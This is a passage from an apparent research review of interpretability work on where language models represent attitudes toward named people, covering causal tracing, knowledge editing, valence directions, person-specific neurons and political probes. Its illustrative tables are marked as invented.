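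Across 2,000 facts per model, recall needed several layers but far from all of them. On average, the name needed no further processing after layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. About a third of the routes in Llama and more than three-quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. Hochman and colleagues also found a second route, usually longer and deeper, for over 80% of the facts in each model. The second route showed up only under intervention, so it is unclear whether the model ever uses it in normal operation. If attitudes have backup routes too, disabling one site and seeing no change would not prove that the site plays no part.

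In most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts, the relation comes before the name. The activations at each token can depend on earlier tokens, so those at "Merkel" may already reflect a question about language. A study of stored attitudes should put the name first, because otherwise the model may have started computing the answer by the time it processes the name.

Tracing may also work less well on models that reason in writing before they answer. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), tracing produced clear maps for models that answered comparison and sorting problems directly, with the important activations in layers 1 to 7. It produced no clear map for models that wrote out their steps on the same problems, though it did show a clear pattern for them on a task that chains two facts. If an assistant writes out its reasoning about a politician before evaluating them, the evaluation might depend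 more on that reasoning than on the activations at the politician's name.

### Does the location say where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used their traces to choose where to edit. Their method, ROME, rewrites one association in the weights of a single middle MLP layer, and it worked well. Its success seemed to confirm that the fact had been stored in that layer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one. Many seemed to sit outside layers 4 to 9, the usual editing range. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. Their measure of success was

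rewrite score = (*p*after − *p*before) / (1 − *p*before)

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, a strong trace at a layer should predict a successful edit there. To test this, Hase and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

rewrite score = *a*(layer) + *b*(layer) × tracing effect + error

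The term *a*(layer) gives each layer its own average, and *b*(layer) allows the trace's effect to vary by layer. *R*² is the share of the variation in edit success that the formula accounts for. It was 0.947 with the layer alone, 0.948 with the layer and the tracing effect, and 0.016 with the tracing effect alone. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

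One could object to the first of these figures because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, which included erasing and strengthening a fact as well as replacing it. The layer alone then explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it explained at most a further 3.2%.

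The one partial exception was Fact Forcing, a task in which the model reads a noised name and the edit has to make it give the correct answer anyway. With constrained fine-tuning, an editing method that limits how far any weight can move, tracing explained about 3% of the variance beyond what the layer already explained, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. The effect is statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001) but small, and the task has little practical use. Because the task copies the set-up of tracing, including the noise, a link between tracing and editing should be easiest to find there. Even so, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

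Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Hochman and colleagues propose, more specifically, that an edit succeeds by intervening in any step that recall requires, whether or not the fact is stored there.

Tracing is still useful. It pointed researchers to the last token of the name, where ROME works best. Researchers also still use it to choose which layers to edit. For example, *Moir* (2026) traces facts in OLMo2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and edits the seven neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect. Averaging traces over many facts may well identify a good range of layers, even if the trace of an individual fact doesn't help.

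*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. It suggests that even average tracing results don't reliably predict where edits will work. Tracing results and editing success were closely correlated across the layers of one model, LLaDA (0.98). The correlation was much weaker in another, Dream (0.33), where edits kept working well beyond the layers that tracing picked out.

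The best defense of localization is that causal tracing measures the wrong thing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sports the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They fine-tuned only certain components and compared ways of choosing them, including causal tracing. Another method was to find the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport rises steeply, since these layers retrieve the fact.

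Both kinds of edit could change the answer to the original prompt, but edits at the lookup layers held up much better when the question was changed to multiple choice. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers came back after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. Probes help explain the difference. They could still recover the athletes' real sports from the early layers almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits, so those edits had mostly changed how the model reported the sport.

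This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit takes effect, not whether it lasts. Guo and colleagues confirm that edits guided by tracing often do no better than updating the whole model. Their own method's advantage was also uneven. When they edited the model to say that every player of one sport plays golf, most ways of choosing which components to edit did about equally well. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) likewise argues for a better search, down to individual neurons. It reports more successful edits than tracing-based methods and less damage to similar facts, but somewhat less fluent text.

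The athlete experiment is probably the more useful precedent for attitudes. If an edit makes a model describe a senator favorably but leaves the old attitude in its early layers, the edit could fail when someone words the question differently.

### Read, used, changed

The claim that an attitude "is at layer 15" needs different evidence depending on whether it means that a researcher can read the attitude there, that the model uses it there, or that layer 15 is the best place to change it.

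Probes can often read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this in Pythia, a family of models published with snapshots from different stages of training. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, a probe could already read the target variable almost perfectly at every model size. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, this changed the answers no more than a push in a random direction. This was a simple push at a single layer, so a more elaborate intervention might have worked.

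The gap between reading and control varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies relations between a category and its members. Reading and control both worked fairly well in two Llama models, whereas Qwen3 14B often allowed reading but little control. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar problem within a single probe for truthfulness. When they split the activations into separate features, the features most closely aligned with the probe did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour.

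To show that a model's attitude toward a person can be read from its activations at the person's name, a probe would have to predict the valence of that attitude for people it was not trained on. It would also have to do so more accurately than their party, fame and record alone would, since otherwise it may only be detecting their party.

To show that the model uses the attitude there, a researcher has to intervene, but an ordinary trace can't separate the attitude from the facts about the person. Restoring the activation at "James" brings back everything about LeBron James at once. If the model's warmth returns too, it might have been stored in that activation, or the model might have worked it out again from the restored facts. The researcher should trace a few plain facts alongside the evaluation and look for an activation that affects one without the other. A change that makes the model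 colder toward a senator while it still gives the right state, party and voting record would be good evidence, provided a random change of the same size has no such effect.

The third claim, about the best place for a change, requires comparing places. A successful edit does not prove location, as Wang and Veitch (2025) showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied Alpaca-7B, whose attention is divided into 1,024 heads, units that each move information separately. Following earlier work, they used probes to pick the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads mostly did nothing.

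That is weaker evidence than it would normally seem, because the random heads often did just as well when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads. Both sets came close to the result of fine-tuning across all the heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were each enough alone, though none of the five had scored well on the probe. So if an edit at layer 15 makes a model more favourable toward a senator, that doesn't show that the unfavourable attitude was located at layer 15. To show that, the researcher would have to optimise the same kind of edit at other layers, including random ones, and find that those edits do worse, either at changing the attitude or at making the change last.

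### A graded score for tracing

Causal tracing tracks the probability of one correct word, but no single word is the correct expression of an attitude. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies tracing to the sentiment of reviews by tracking the token the model originally predicted. This is workable when the answer is a label such as "positive", but it doesn't capture how strong the attitude is, and a restoration that shifts the model from "admirable" to "impressive" would count as a failure.

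One remedy is to use the 1-to-7 rating again, but to calculate it from the model's probabilities instead of from repeated answers. Let *p*(*d*) be the probability of digit *d*, scaled so that the seven probabilities add up to 1. The average rating, and its conversion to valence as before, are then

*r* = Σ *d* × *p*(*d*), *s* = (*r* − 4)/3

The following invented numbers are for one senator:

| Run | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | *p*(6) | Average rating | Valence |
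|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Restored | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.33 |

A researcher who traced only the model's original answer, 6, would find that restoring the activation recovered 0.05 of the lost 0.60, or 8%, and would dismiss the activation. Measured by valence, the restoration recovered 0.33 of the lost 0.50, or two-thirds.

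When the model has to choose between two words, such as "good" and "bad", a similar measure is the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure for facts, partly because it can reveal components that suppress the answer, which probability can miss. With attitudes, such a component might reflect the assistant's trained caution and make a harsh verdict more neutral.

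In the corrupted run, adding noise to the name leaves the model without a specific person to rate, so it may default to 4 or refuse. Swapping in another senator of the same party, with a name of the same length, keeps the prompt natural and rules out party as the explanation. The two senators' baseline scores need to be far apart because the recovered share is calculated by dividing by the gap between them, and a small gap would turn ordinary random variation into large percentages.

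A rating is only one way for a model to express an attitude. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the heads the probe had picked kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores but had none in the text the model wrote. Any site that a rating-based trace finds should therefore also be tested by changing the activation there, having the model describe the person freely, and having other models rate the description.

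## Looking for a general good–bad direction

Under the computation hypothesis, a model places people on the same good–bad scale that it uses for restaurants and films. Researchers have found directions in many models that behave like such a scale, but nearly all their tests use film reviews, emotional stories or everyday events. So we mostly have to infer whether a named politician has a stable place on the scale.

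### From contrasting examples to a direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, began this line of work with GPT-2 small and several Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote artificial film reviews that differed only in a few words, so that one called a film "incredible" and another called it "horrible". The simplest way to get a direction from such examples is to average the activations at the positive words, do the same at the negative words, and subtract:

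*v* = mean *h*(positive) − mean *h*(negative), *u* = *v* / length of *v*

The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets share, such as being film reviews. Dividing by the length makes *u* one unit long, so *u* · *h* gives the position of an activation *h* on the scale.

Another option is to train a probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the probe and the difference of means gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Tigges and colleagues tried five methods in all, and the directions from any two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.73.

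To find out whether the model uses the direction, a researcher changes an activation along *u* and leaves the rest alone:

- removal: *h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*
- reversal: *h*′ = *h* − 2(*u* · *h*)*u*
- swap: *h*′ = *h* + (*u* · *g* − *u* · *h*)*u*, where *g* is the activation from a text with the opposite sentiment

In two dimensions, if *h* = (3, 4) and *u* = (1, 0), removing the component of *h* along *u* gives (0, 4), and reversing it gives (−3, 4). The same change along random directions serves as a control.

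Tigges and colleagues ran their main test on real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

The size of such effects depends on how researchers find the direction. Tigges and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping along it changes the model's output as much as possible. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping along the resulting direction reversed the model's classification of real reviews 53.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the difference of means. A weak effect from a difference of means is therefore poor evidence that a model has no usable good–bad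 direction.

### When the sentiment sits at a name

The model stored much of the sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas. Removing the direction only at commas lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the drop from removing it everywhere. Apparently the model summarizes a clause at the comma and uses that summary later.

Names can play the same role. In one set of stories, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous". Attention in Pythia-2.8B carried the sentiment from the comma after the statement about John to the next mention of his name, and later parts of the model used it from there. When Tigges and colleagues put irrelevant sentences between the statements and the question, the model relied even more on the punctuation. With 22 tokens of filler,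 the full stops mattered 15% more than the statements.

The sentiment at "John" came from the sentence about parties, and swapping "hates" and "loves" would reverse it, so it doesn't show a lasting attitude stored with the name. It also concerns how John feels about parties, not how the model rates John. A probe applied to a senator's name at the end of a news story could similarly measure only the story's tone. This is another reason to put the name before any other text about the person.

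GPT-2 small shows a hint of something more lasting. When Shwartz and colleagues had it continue sentences that gave only a first name, Bernie and Donald led to the most negative text. Some of this ranking is probably noise, since Alice led to the most negative text in the larger GPT-2 XL. They scored the text and not the activations, so their result can't show whether "Donald" alone registers as negative on the direction that Tigges and colleagues found in the same model, though this would be easy to test.

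Berg and Kaiser (2026) showed in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* that a model can also attach valence to a label when no words carry it. They had models describe two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. Then they ran the finished conversation through the model again and added a valence direction to the activations in one zone's passages. They switched the direction off before asking the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was identical every time, yet in five of the seven models, more positive valence made the model more likely to choose that zone. The valence also affected the models' predictions about a person who had visited neither zone, which suggests that they treated it as a property of the zone.

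Their direction was a difference of means with a correction:

*v* = (*I* − *U*ᵀ*U*)(mean *h*(positive) − mean *h*(negative))

The rows of *U* are the ten main directions along which neutral passages vary, and *I* is the identity matrix. The formula removes the part of the difference that lies along these directions. In work on people, the directions could be computed from neutral biographies, but removing them might also remove differences of party or profession that the attitude depends on.

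An evaluation attached to a zone resembles an attitude toward a person more closely than the sentiment of a film review does. But Berg and Kaiser introduced the evaluation during the conversation, whereas a stored attitude would have to come from the weights. The effect was also nearly absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. A base model and an assistant could therefore represent a politician's name with much the same valence but act on it differently.

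### How much a single direction captures

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured what a single direction leaves out. They built 3,536 texts from 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, written in four tones and for four kinds of reader. For event *s* in style *k*, the sentiment difference is

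Δ(*s*, *k*) = *h*(good version) − *h*(bad version)

They added up these differences and scaled the sum to a length of 1, which gave a shared direction *B*. The remainder for each pair of texts is

*R*(*s*, *k*) = Δ(*s*, *k*) − (Δ(*s*, *k*) · *B*)*B*

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average difference for new events pointed close to *B*, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. But for individual pairs, *B* accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference, and removing it left 83–91% of the length. These ranges are consistent because squared lengths add up, so if *B* accounts for 19% of the squared length, removing it leaves √0.81, or 90%, of the original length.

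A share of 17–30% is large for one direction, since a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions would capture well under 0.1%. But most of the difference between a good and a bad version of the same event lies in other directions, and some of that depends on tone and audience. Du and colleagues pushed Llama along tone directions after removing *B* from them. A judge model preferred the tone of the resulting text in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the texts kept the good or bad outcome the prompt requested.

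A valence probe trained only on formal obituaries might therefore do badly on casual insults, so the training texts should vary in tone.

### Whether good and bad share a scale

A single direction treats good and bad as opposite ends of one scale. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, argues that models process them separately. The experiments used three small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 100 sets of prompts. In one set, the user has been accepted to a PhD program, has been rejected, or has merely received an email about it. Venkatesh patched activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one, layer by layer, and scored the model's next word:

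score = mean log *p*(positive words) − mean log *p*(negative words)

Good news had its strongest effect 53–66% of the way through the layers, and bad news 14–27% of the way through. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" are easy to recognise early, while a warm response requires more context.

There are reasons to doubt the early peak. Bad news lowers the score, so the layer that matters most should be the one with the largest drop. Venkatesh defines the top layer as the one with the maximum effect, but doesn't explain how this applies to negative numbers. If the code took the highest number, it would select layers where patching did almost nothing, and these could well be the early ones. The list of negative words is also odd because it consists mostly of neutral acknowledgements such as "okay", "noted" and "received". The prompts ranked in a broadly similar order with two other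 word lists, but that check covered only the output scores, not the layers.

The steering results fit a single scale fairly well. Adding the good-news direction raised the score for 92–100% of neutral prompts, and subtracting it lowered the score for 70–84%. The bad-news direction was less consistent. Its effect was inverted in Llama and weak in Qwen.

Tigges and colleagues point out that the choice between one scale and two is partly a matter of description. Suppose that *e* is a direction for how strongly evaluative a word is, and *y* is the direction from bad to good. Then separate directions for positive and negative are just combinations of these:

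positive = *e* + *y*, negative = *e* − *y*

For people, *e* could be worth measuring too, because it would distinguish people whom *y* scores the same. A divisive president might score zero on *y* because praise and blame cancel out, and an obscure county commissioner might score zero because the model associates the name with neither.

### A direction from nine emotions

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) found a valence direction without labelling any text as good or bad. Radwan collected about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions, including anger, fear and joy, plus a neutral category, then averaged the activations within each category to get nine centroids. The valence direction is the line along which these centroids spread out most (their first principal component).

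In Llama 3 8B, the positions of film reviews on this line separated positive from negative reviews with an AUC of 0.772. AUC is the chance that a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier trained on 6,920 labelled reviews reached 0.828.

Removing the direction lowered the accuracy of sentiment classification by 5.5 percentage points in Llama 3 8B, 15.8 in Qwen3 1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3 8B. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The 37.2-point drop is close to the 38 points that Tigges and colleagues found, but they tested the model's own answers. Radwan trained a separate classifier on the intact activations and didn't retrain it after the removal, so the drops show only that this classifier relied on the direction.

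A retrained classifier might still have read the sentiment from the rest of the activations. The 37-point drop in Qwen3 8B has another problem, because Radwan's paper reports that the direction is clearest at layer 31 but gives the removal result for layer 23.

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 models using nearly the same method. The valence directions agreed almost perfectly between different sizes of Qwen3 (*r* = 0.995) but much less between model families (*r* = 0.585). A researcher who wants to place politicians on the scale should therefore extract the direction separately for each model.

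### From the mood of a text to the model's own evaluation

A direction for emotional tone may not measure evaluation at all. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports that raters scored text steered toward positive emotions at 7.29 out of 10 for valence, and text steered toward negative emotions at 1.08. But the anger direction also made the text extremely profane, which is better evidence of the text's mood than of the model's opinion of anyone.

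Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to the model's own evaluation by starting from its choices. They repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks, inferred how much each model preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict these preferences. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the preferences at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which mainly captures what a task is about, did worse.

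They then gave Gemma an evil persona. The preference probe, which had rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, now rated harmful tasks higher. The probe on the embedding model kept the original order. The direction therefore seems to follow the preferences of whichever character the model is playing, as the character hypothesis would predict for attitudes. It is not the only such direction, since Gilg and colleagues found several independent ones that tracked the same preferences.

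Papers disagree about which models respond to a push along directions like these:

| Model family | Radwan | Berg and Kaiser | Gilg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Works | Works | Not tested |
| Mistral | Works | Works | Not tested |
| Qwen | No effect in Qwen3 1.7B or 8B | Works in two of three models | No comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B |
| Gemma | No effect in a small Gemma 4 | No robust effect in Gemma-3-27B | Works in Gemma-3-27B |

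Radwan's conclusion that researchers can read valence in Qwen and Gemma but can't steer it is too broad. Venkatesh steered two Qwen models, and Gilg and colleagues shifted how often Gemma chose a task from about 1% to 99%. Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect in the same Gemma model, but they built their direction from emotional passages and stopped applying it before the model chose. If steering fails to change a model's attitude toward a senator, the cause may be the direction, the layer or the strength.

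### Reading people on the scale, and editing it

A shared scale would make a model's evaluations of many people comparable. For person *p*, a researcher could read the activation at the end of the name and subtract the average for the control names:

*z*(*p*) = *u* · *h*(*p*) − average of *u* · *h* for the controls

This reading would be useful if it predicted the baseline *A*(*p*), measured from the model's answers, for people not used to find *u*. If it didn't, that would be evidence against a stored verdict on this scale, but the model might still work out the evaluation later, when it reads the question.

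Editing the scale itself is a bad way to change one attitude, as some invented positions show:

| Change at every name | Judge | Mayor | Senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Add 0.4*u* | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remove *u* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse *u* | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Adding 0.4*u* brings the senator up to zero but raises everyone else by the same amount, so the senator is still 0.9 below the judge. Removing *u* erases every difference along it, including those that people's records justify, and reversing it makes the senator the favourite. To target the senator, an edit has to act only where the model processes the senator's name, or change whatever puts the senator at −0.4, which may be a feature specific to that person.

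The scale may also affect judgments that have nothing to do with people. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77 on a range from −10 to 10. Reversing the model's moral direction made its estimates of objects' prices more accurate but didn't change its ratings of animals' size. In large closed models, morality didn't affect grammar scores, but some still rated an object as less valuable when the sentence around it described a wrong.

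## Looking for what is specific to one person

An edit meant to affect only one senator has to target something in the model that is specific to that senator. Several lines of research have found parts of models that respond to particular people, but almost all of this work tested whether the model recognises the person or recalls facts about them, not how it evaluates them.

### Neurons for famous people

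In 2005 neuroscientists reported cells in the human brain that responded to particular celebrities. One fired for Halle Berry's photograph, a drawing of her, or her written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues described similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images with captions. Every version of CLIP they examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. They labelled about 650 images by hand and found that when the neuron fired more than 30 standard deviations from zero, over 90% of the images related to Trump.

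The neuron responded more weakly to Mike Pence, Steve Bannon and "Make America Great Again" hats, while photos of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags pushed it below zero. These neurons show which things CLIP associates with a person, and those associations need not reflect a political judgment. CLIP's Hitler neuron, for example, also responded to German food. Goh and colleagues didn't test whether CLIP evaluates anyone.

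Most people that CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own and are represented by combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron helps to represent Pence, for example, so disabling it could affect both men. CLIP can also recognise something without a dedicated neuron. It could often tell that a photo was taken in San Francisco, although OpenAI found no neuron for the city. Goh and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to get a neuron if they provoke strong reactions. If so, a study limited to people with their own neurons would mostly cover polarising figures.

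Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons of this kind in seven language models. They ran several prompts about each person, place or organisation and scored every neuron by

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

where *z* is the neuron's activity at the end of the name, measured relative to its activity on general prompts. A high score means that the neuron responds to the name strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the 200 names.

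They then reversed the sign of Barack Obama's neuron and tripled its strength. On a scale that compares recall with that for unfamiliar names, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. In another experiment, they replaced the person's name in each question with "X" and activated that person's neuron at that position. For questions the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong neuron.

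Suppressing the neuron had a clear, specific effect for 131 of the 200 names, but for only 26 of the 48 people, some of whom are mythical or legendary, such as Thor and King Arthur. It had this effect for Obama, Trump and Al Gore, but not for George W. Bush or Aung San Suu Kyi. The evidence was weaker in the other model families. Some neurons also seem to correspond to a word more than to a person, since Helen of Troy and the city of Troy had the same one.

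Some of the templates used to find the neurons mentioned a person's "reputation" or "main criticism", but the suppression and activation experiments scored only factual answers. It would be easy to suppress Obama's neuron and ask the model to rate him. A shift to a neutral rating would fit both the storage and the computation hypotheses, though, because the model would have lost access to the facts as well as to any stored verdict.

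### Features, and whether the model knows the name

Since many people have no neuron of their own, researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many separate features, each active only occasionally:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *a* is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. Anthropic used this method to find features for individual people in its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the chemist Rosalind Franklin. Features of this kind respond to names or descriptions in many languages, and to images. This is evidence that the model represents who a person is, but not evidence of how it evaluates them.

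A feature's label can also mislead. Researchers usually name a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active in text that has nothing to do with the bridge. A researcher who weakened a "Senator X" feature to change one attitude might therefore affect much unrelated text.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that track whether the model recognizes a name. They counted a name as known if Gemma 2 answered at least two questions about it correctly, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active at "Michael Jordan" and another at the misspelling "Michael Joordan". When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature could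 make it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The features tracked recognition rather than approval, and the only people in the main experiments were basketball players.

An invented name differs from a senator's in more than valence, because it also activates the "unknown" feature, which disrupts the attention that retrieves facts. This is another reason for controls in work on attitudes to include real people whom the model rates near zero.

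### Reading and writing at the name

Hernandez, Li and Andreas took a more direct approach with a method called REMEDI, which uses an ordinary phrase to change what a model represents about someone. As Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) explain in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, it alters the activation at the last token of the name:

*h*′ = *h*(person) + *d*, where *d* = *W* *h*(attribute) + *b*

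Here *h*(attribute) is the average activation for a phrase such as "plays the oboe". REMEDI learns *W* and *b* from thousands of examples, so that the edited model completes "John went to work at" with something like "the concert hall". We can also use *d* to read which attributes the model already gives a person. If *h*(person) · *d* is higher for "plays the oboe" than for "plays the tuba", the model probably represents the person as an oboist.

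REMEDI worked much better for editing facts than for reading them. In GPT-J, edits that contradicted a known fact took effect 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for stating the new fact in the prompt. The edits never changed answers about similar people, because REMEDI acts only where the edited person's name appears. Its read-outs correlated only weakly with the model's mistakes, at 0.26 for facts learned in training and 0.24 for facts in the prompt.

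Hernandez and colleagues tested occupations, locations and similar facts, but no evaluations. A researcher could try adding "is admirable" or "is contemptible" instead, but the edit might also change facts that usually go with the new attribute. After Hernandez and colleagues gave the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler the attribute "domain of activity is opera", GPT-J generated text describing him as a composer born in Venice. Writing "is contemptible" at a senator's name might similarly produce invented scandals.

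### Political directions

Research on politicians' ideology comes closer to attitudes. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–21 Congress. The prompt said little about the politicians beyond their names. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to predict a standard ideology score based on roll-call votes, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For politicians outside the training set, the best heads reached rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.86. When the researchers shuffled the scores among politicians, the correlation was about 0.15.

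A probe that detected only party could do about as well. If two equally large parties have scores that don't overlap, party alone gives a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, and the Congress studied nearly met those conditions. The headline figure therefore can't show whether the heads distinguish a moderate Republican from a hard-line one. The probes do detect more than party membership, because they also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets without retraining, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80.

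Even so, Kim and colleagues asked the models to write as each politician, so their probes measured something closer to the opinions a model attributes to a politician than to its own attitude toward that politician. A model could accurately place Ted Cruz on the right without liking or disliking him.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled with the author's party. At layer 18, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation. The difference of means reached an AUC of only 0.715. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it answered correctly only 64.4% of the time.

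Tam then changed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 prompts, including "Bernie Sanders represents". Pushing them to the left produced "a champion of the working class", and pushing them to the right produced "the radical left". Removing the direction produced a plain biography that mentioned Vermont and the Senate.

The Sanders example also shows why ideology differs from valence. The rightward push made the description of Sanders less favourable, but it would probably make a description of Cruz more favourable. A push along a true valence direction should make both more favourable. Tam's pushes may also have made the model write as a partisan, which would fit the character hypothesis better than a stored verdict on Sanders. Hu, Yang and colleagues similarly warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis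 can mix several political concepts.

The two are easy to confuse in practice because models tend to rate politicians on the left more warmly. If *u* is the valence direction and *w* is the ideology direction, each one unit long, a researcher can remove the overlap:

*u*′ = *u* − (*u* · *w*)*w*

If *u* and *w* have a cosine similarity of 0.6, *u*′ keeps 80% of *u*'s length. But if a model dislikes a senator because of the senator's politics, the subtraction removes part of the real attitude. It is safer to report results for both *u* and *u*′, and to compare people within the same party.

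*The Neutral Mask* (2026), which studies congressional tweets, concludes that alignment training leaves a model's partisan structure intact. If the same is true of attitudes toward named people, an assistant could give balanced answers about a senator while its activations still encoded a strong evaluation.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe impressions of people on two scales, warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on it). Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, looked for both in three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model write 274,830 messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous", then trained probes to recover the traits from that model's activations.

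At the best layers, the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were about 75–90% for warmth and 75–85% for competence. Asking the models was less reliable. When the "user" asked how they came across, the models' answers about warmth matched the intended trait only 48–52% of the time, about the same as guessing, because the models nearly always chose the flattering option.

Deas and McKeown measured a model's evaluation, or something close to it, of a message's anonymous author rather than of a named person. The labels also came from traits the model had been told to imitate, so the probes may detect the writing style the model associates with a friendly person.

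The two scales are still worth trying on names. A model might represent one politician as kind but ineffective and another as ruthless but capable, and a single valence score could put both near zero. Making the ruthless politician seem kinder would then require a different edit from making that politician seem more capable.

### Four tests for the three hypotheses

None of this research establishes whether a model stores its attitude toward a person, computes it from facts, or expresses the assistant's habits. Four tests could help to separate these possibilities:

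| Test | Storage | Computation | Character or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read valence from a bare name | Predicts the model's ratings, even within a party | Adds little to what party and record predict | Changes with a persona set beforehand |
| Swap valence between two names | Ratings move toward each other's, facts stay | Ratings mostly stay | Ratings mostly stay |
| Remove valence at the name | Rating becomes neutral, facts stay | Rating and facts both stay | Rating and facts both stay |
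| Contradict the person's deeds | Rating barely moves | Rating moves about as far as an invented person's | Rating moves only if a habit applies |

The swap and removal tests can't distinguish the model's computation from the character it is playing, so the researcher should repeat all four tests with different personas and, where possible, on the base model.

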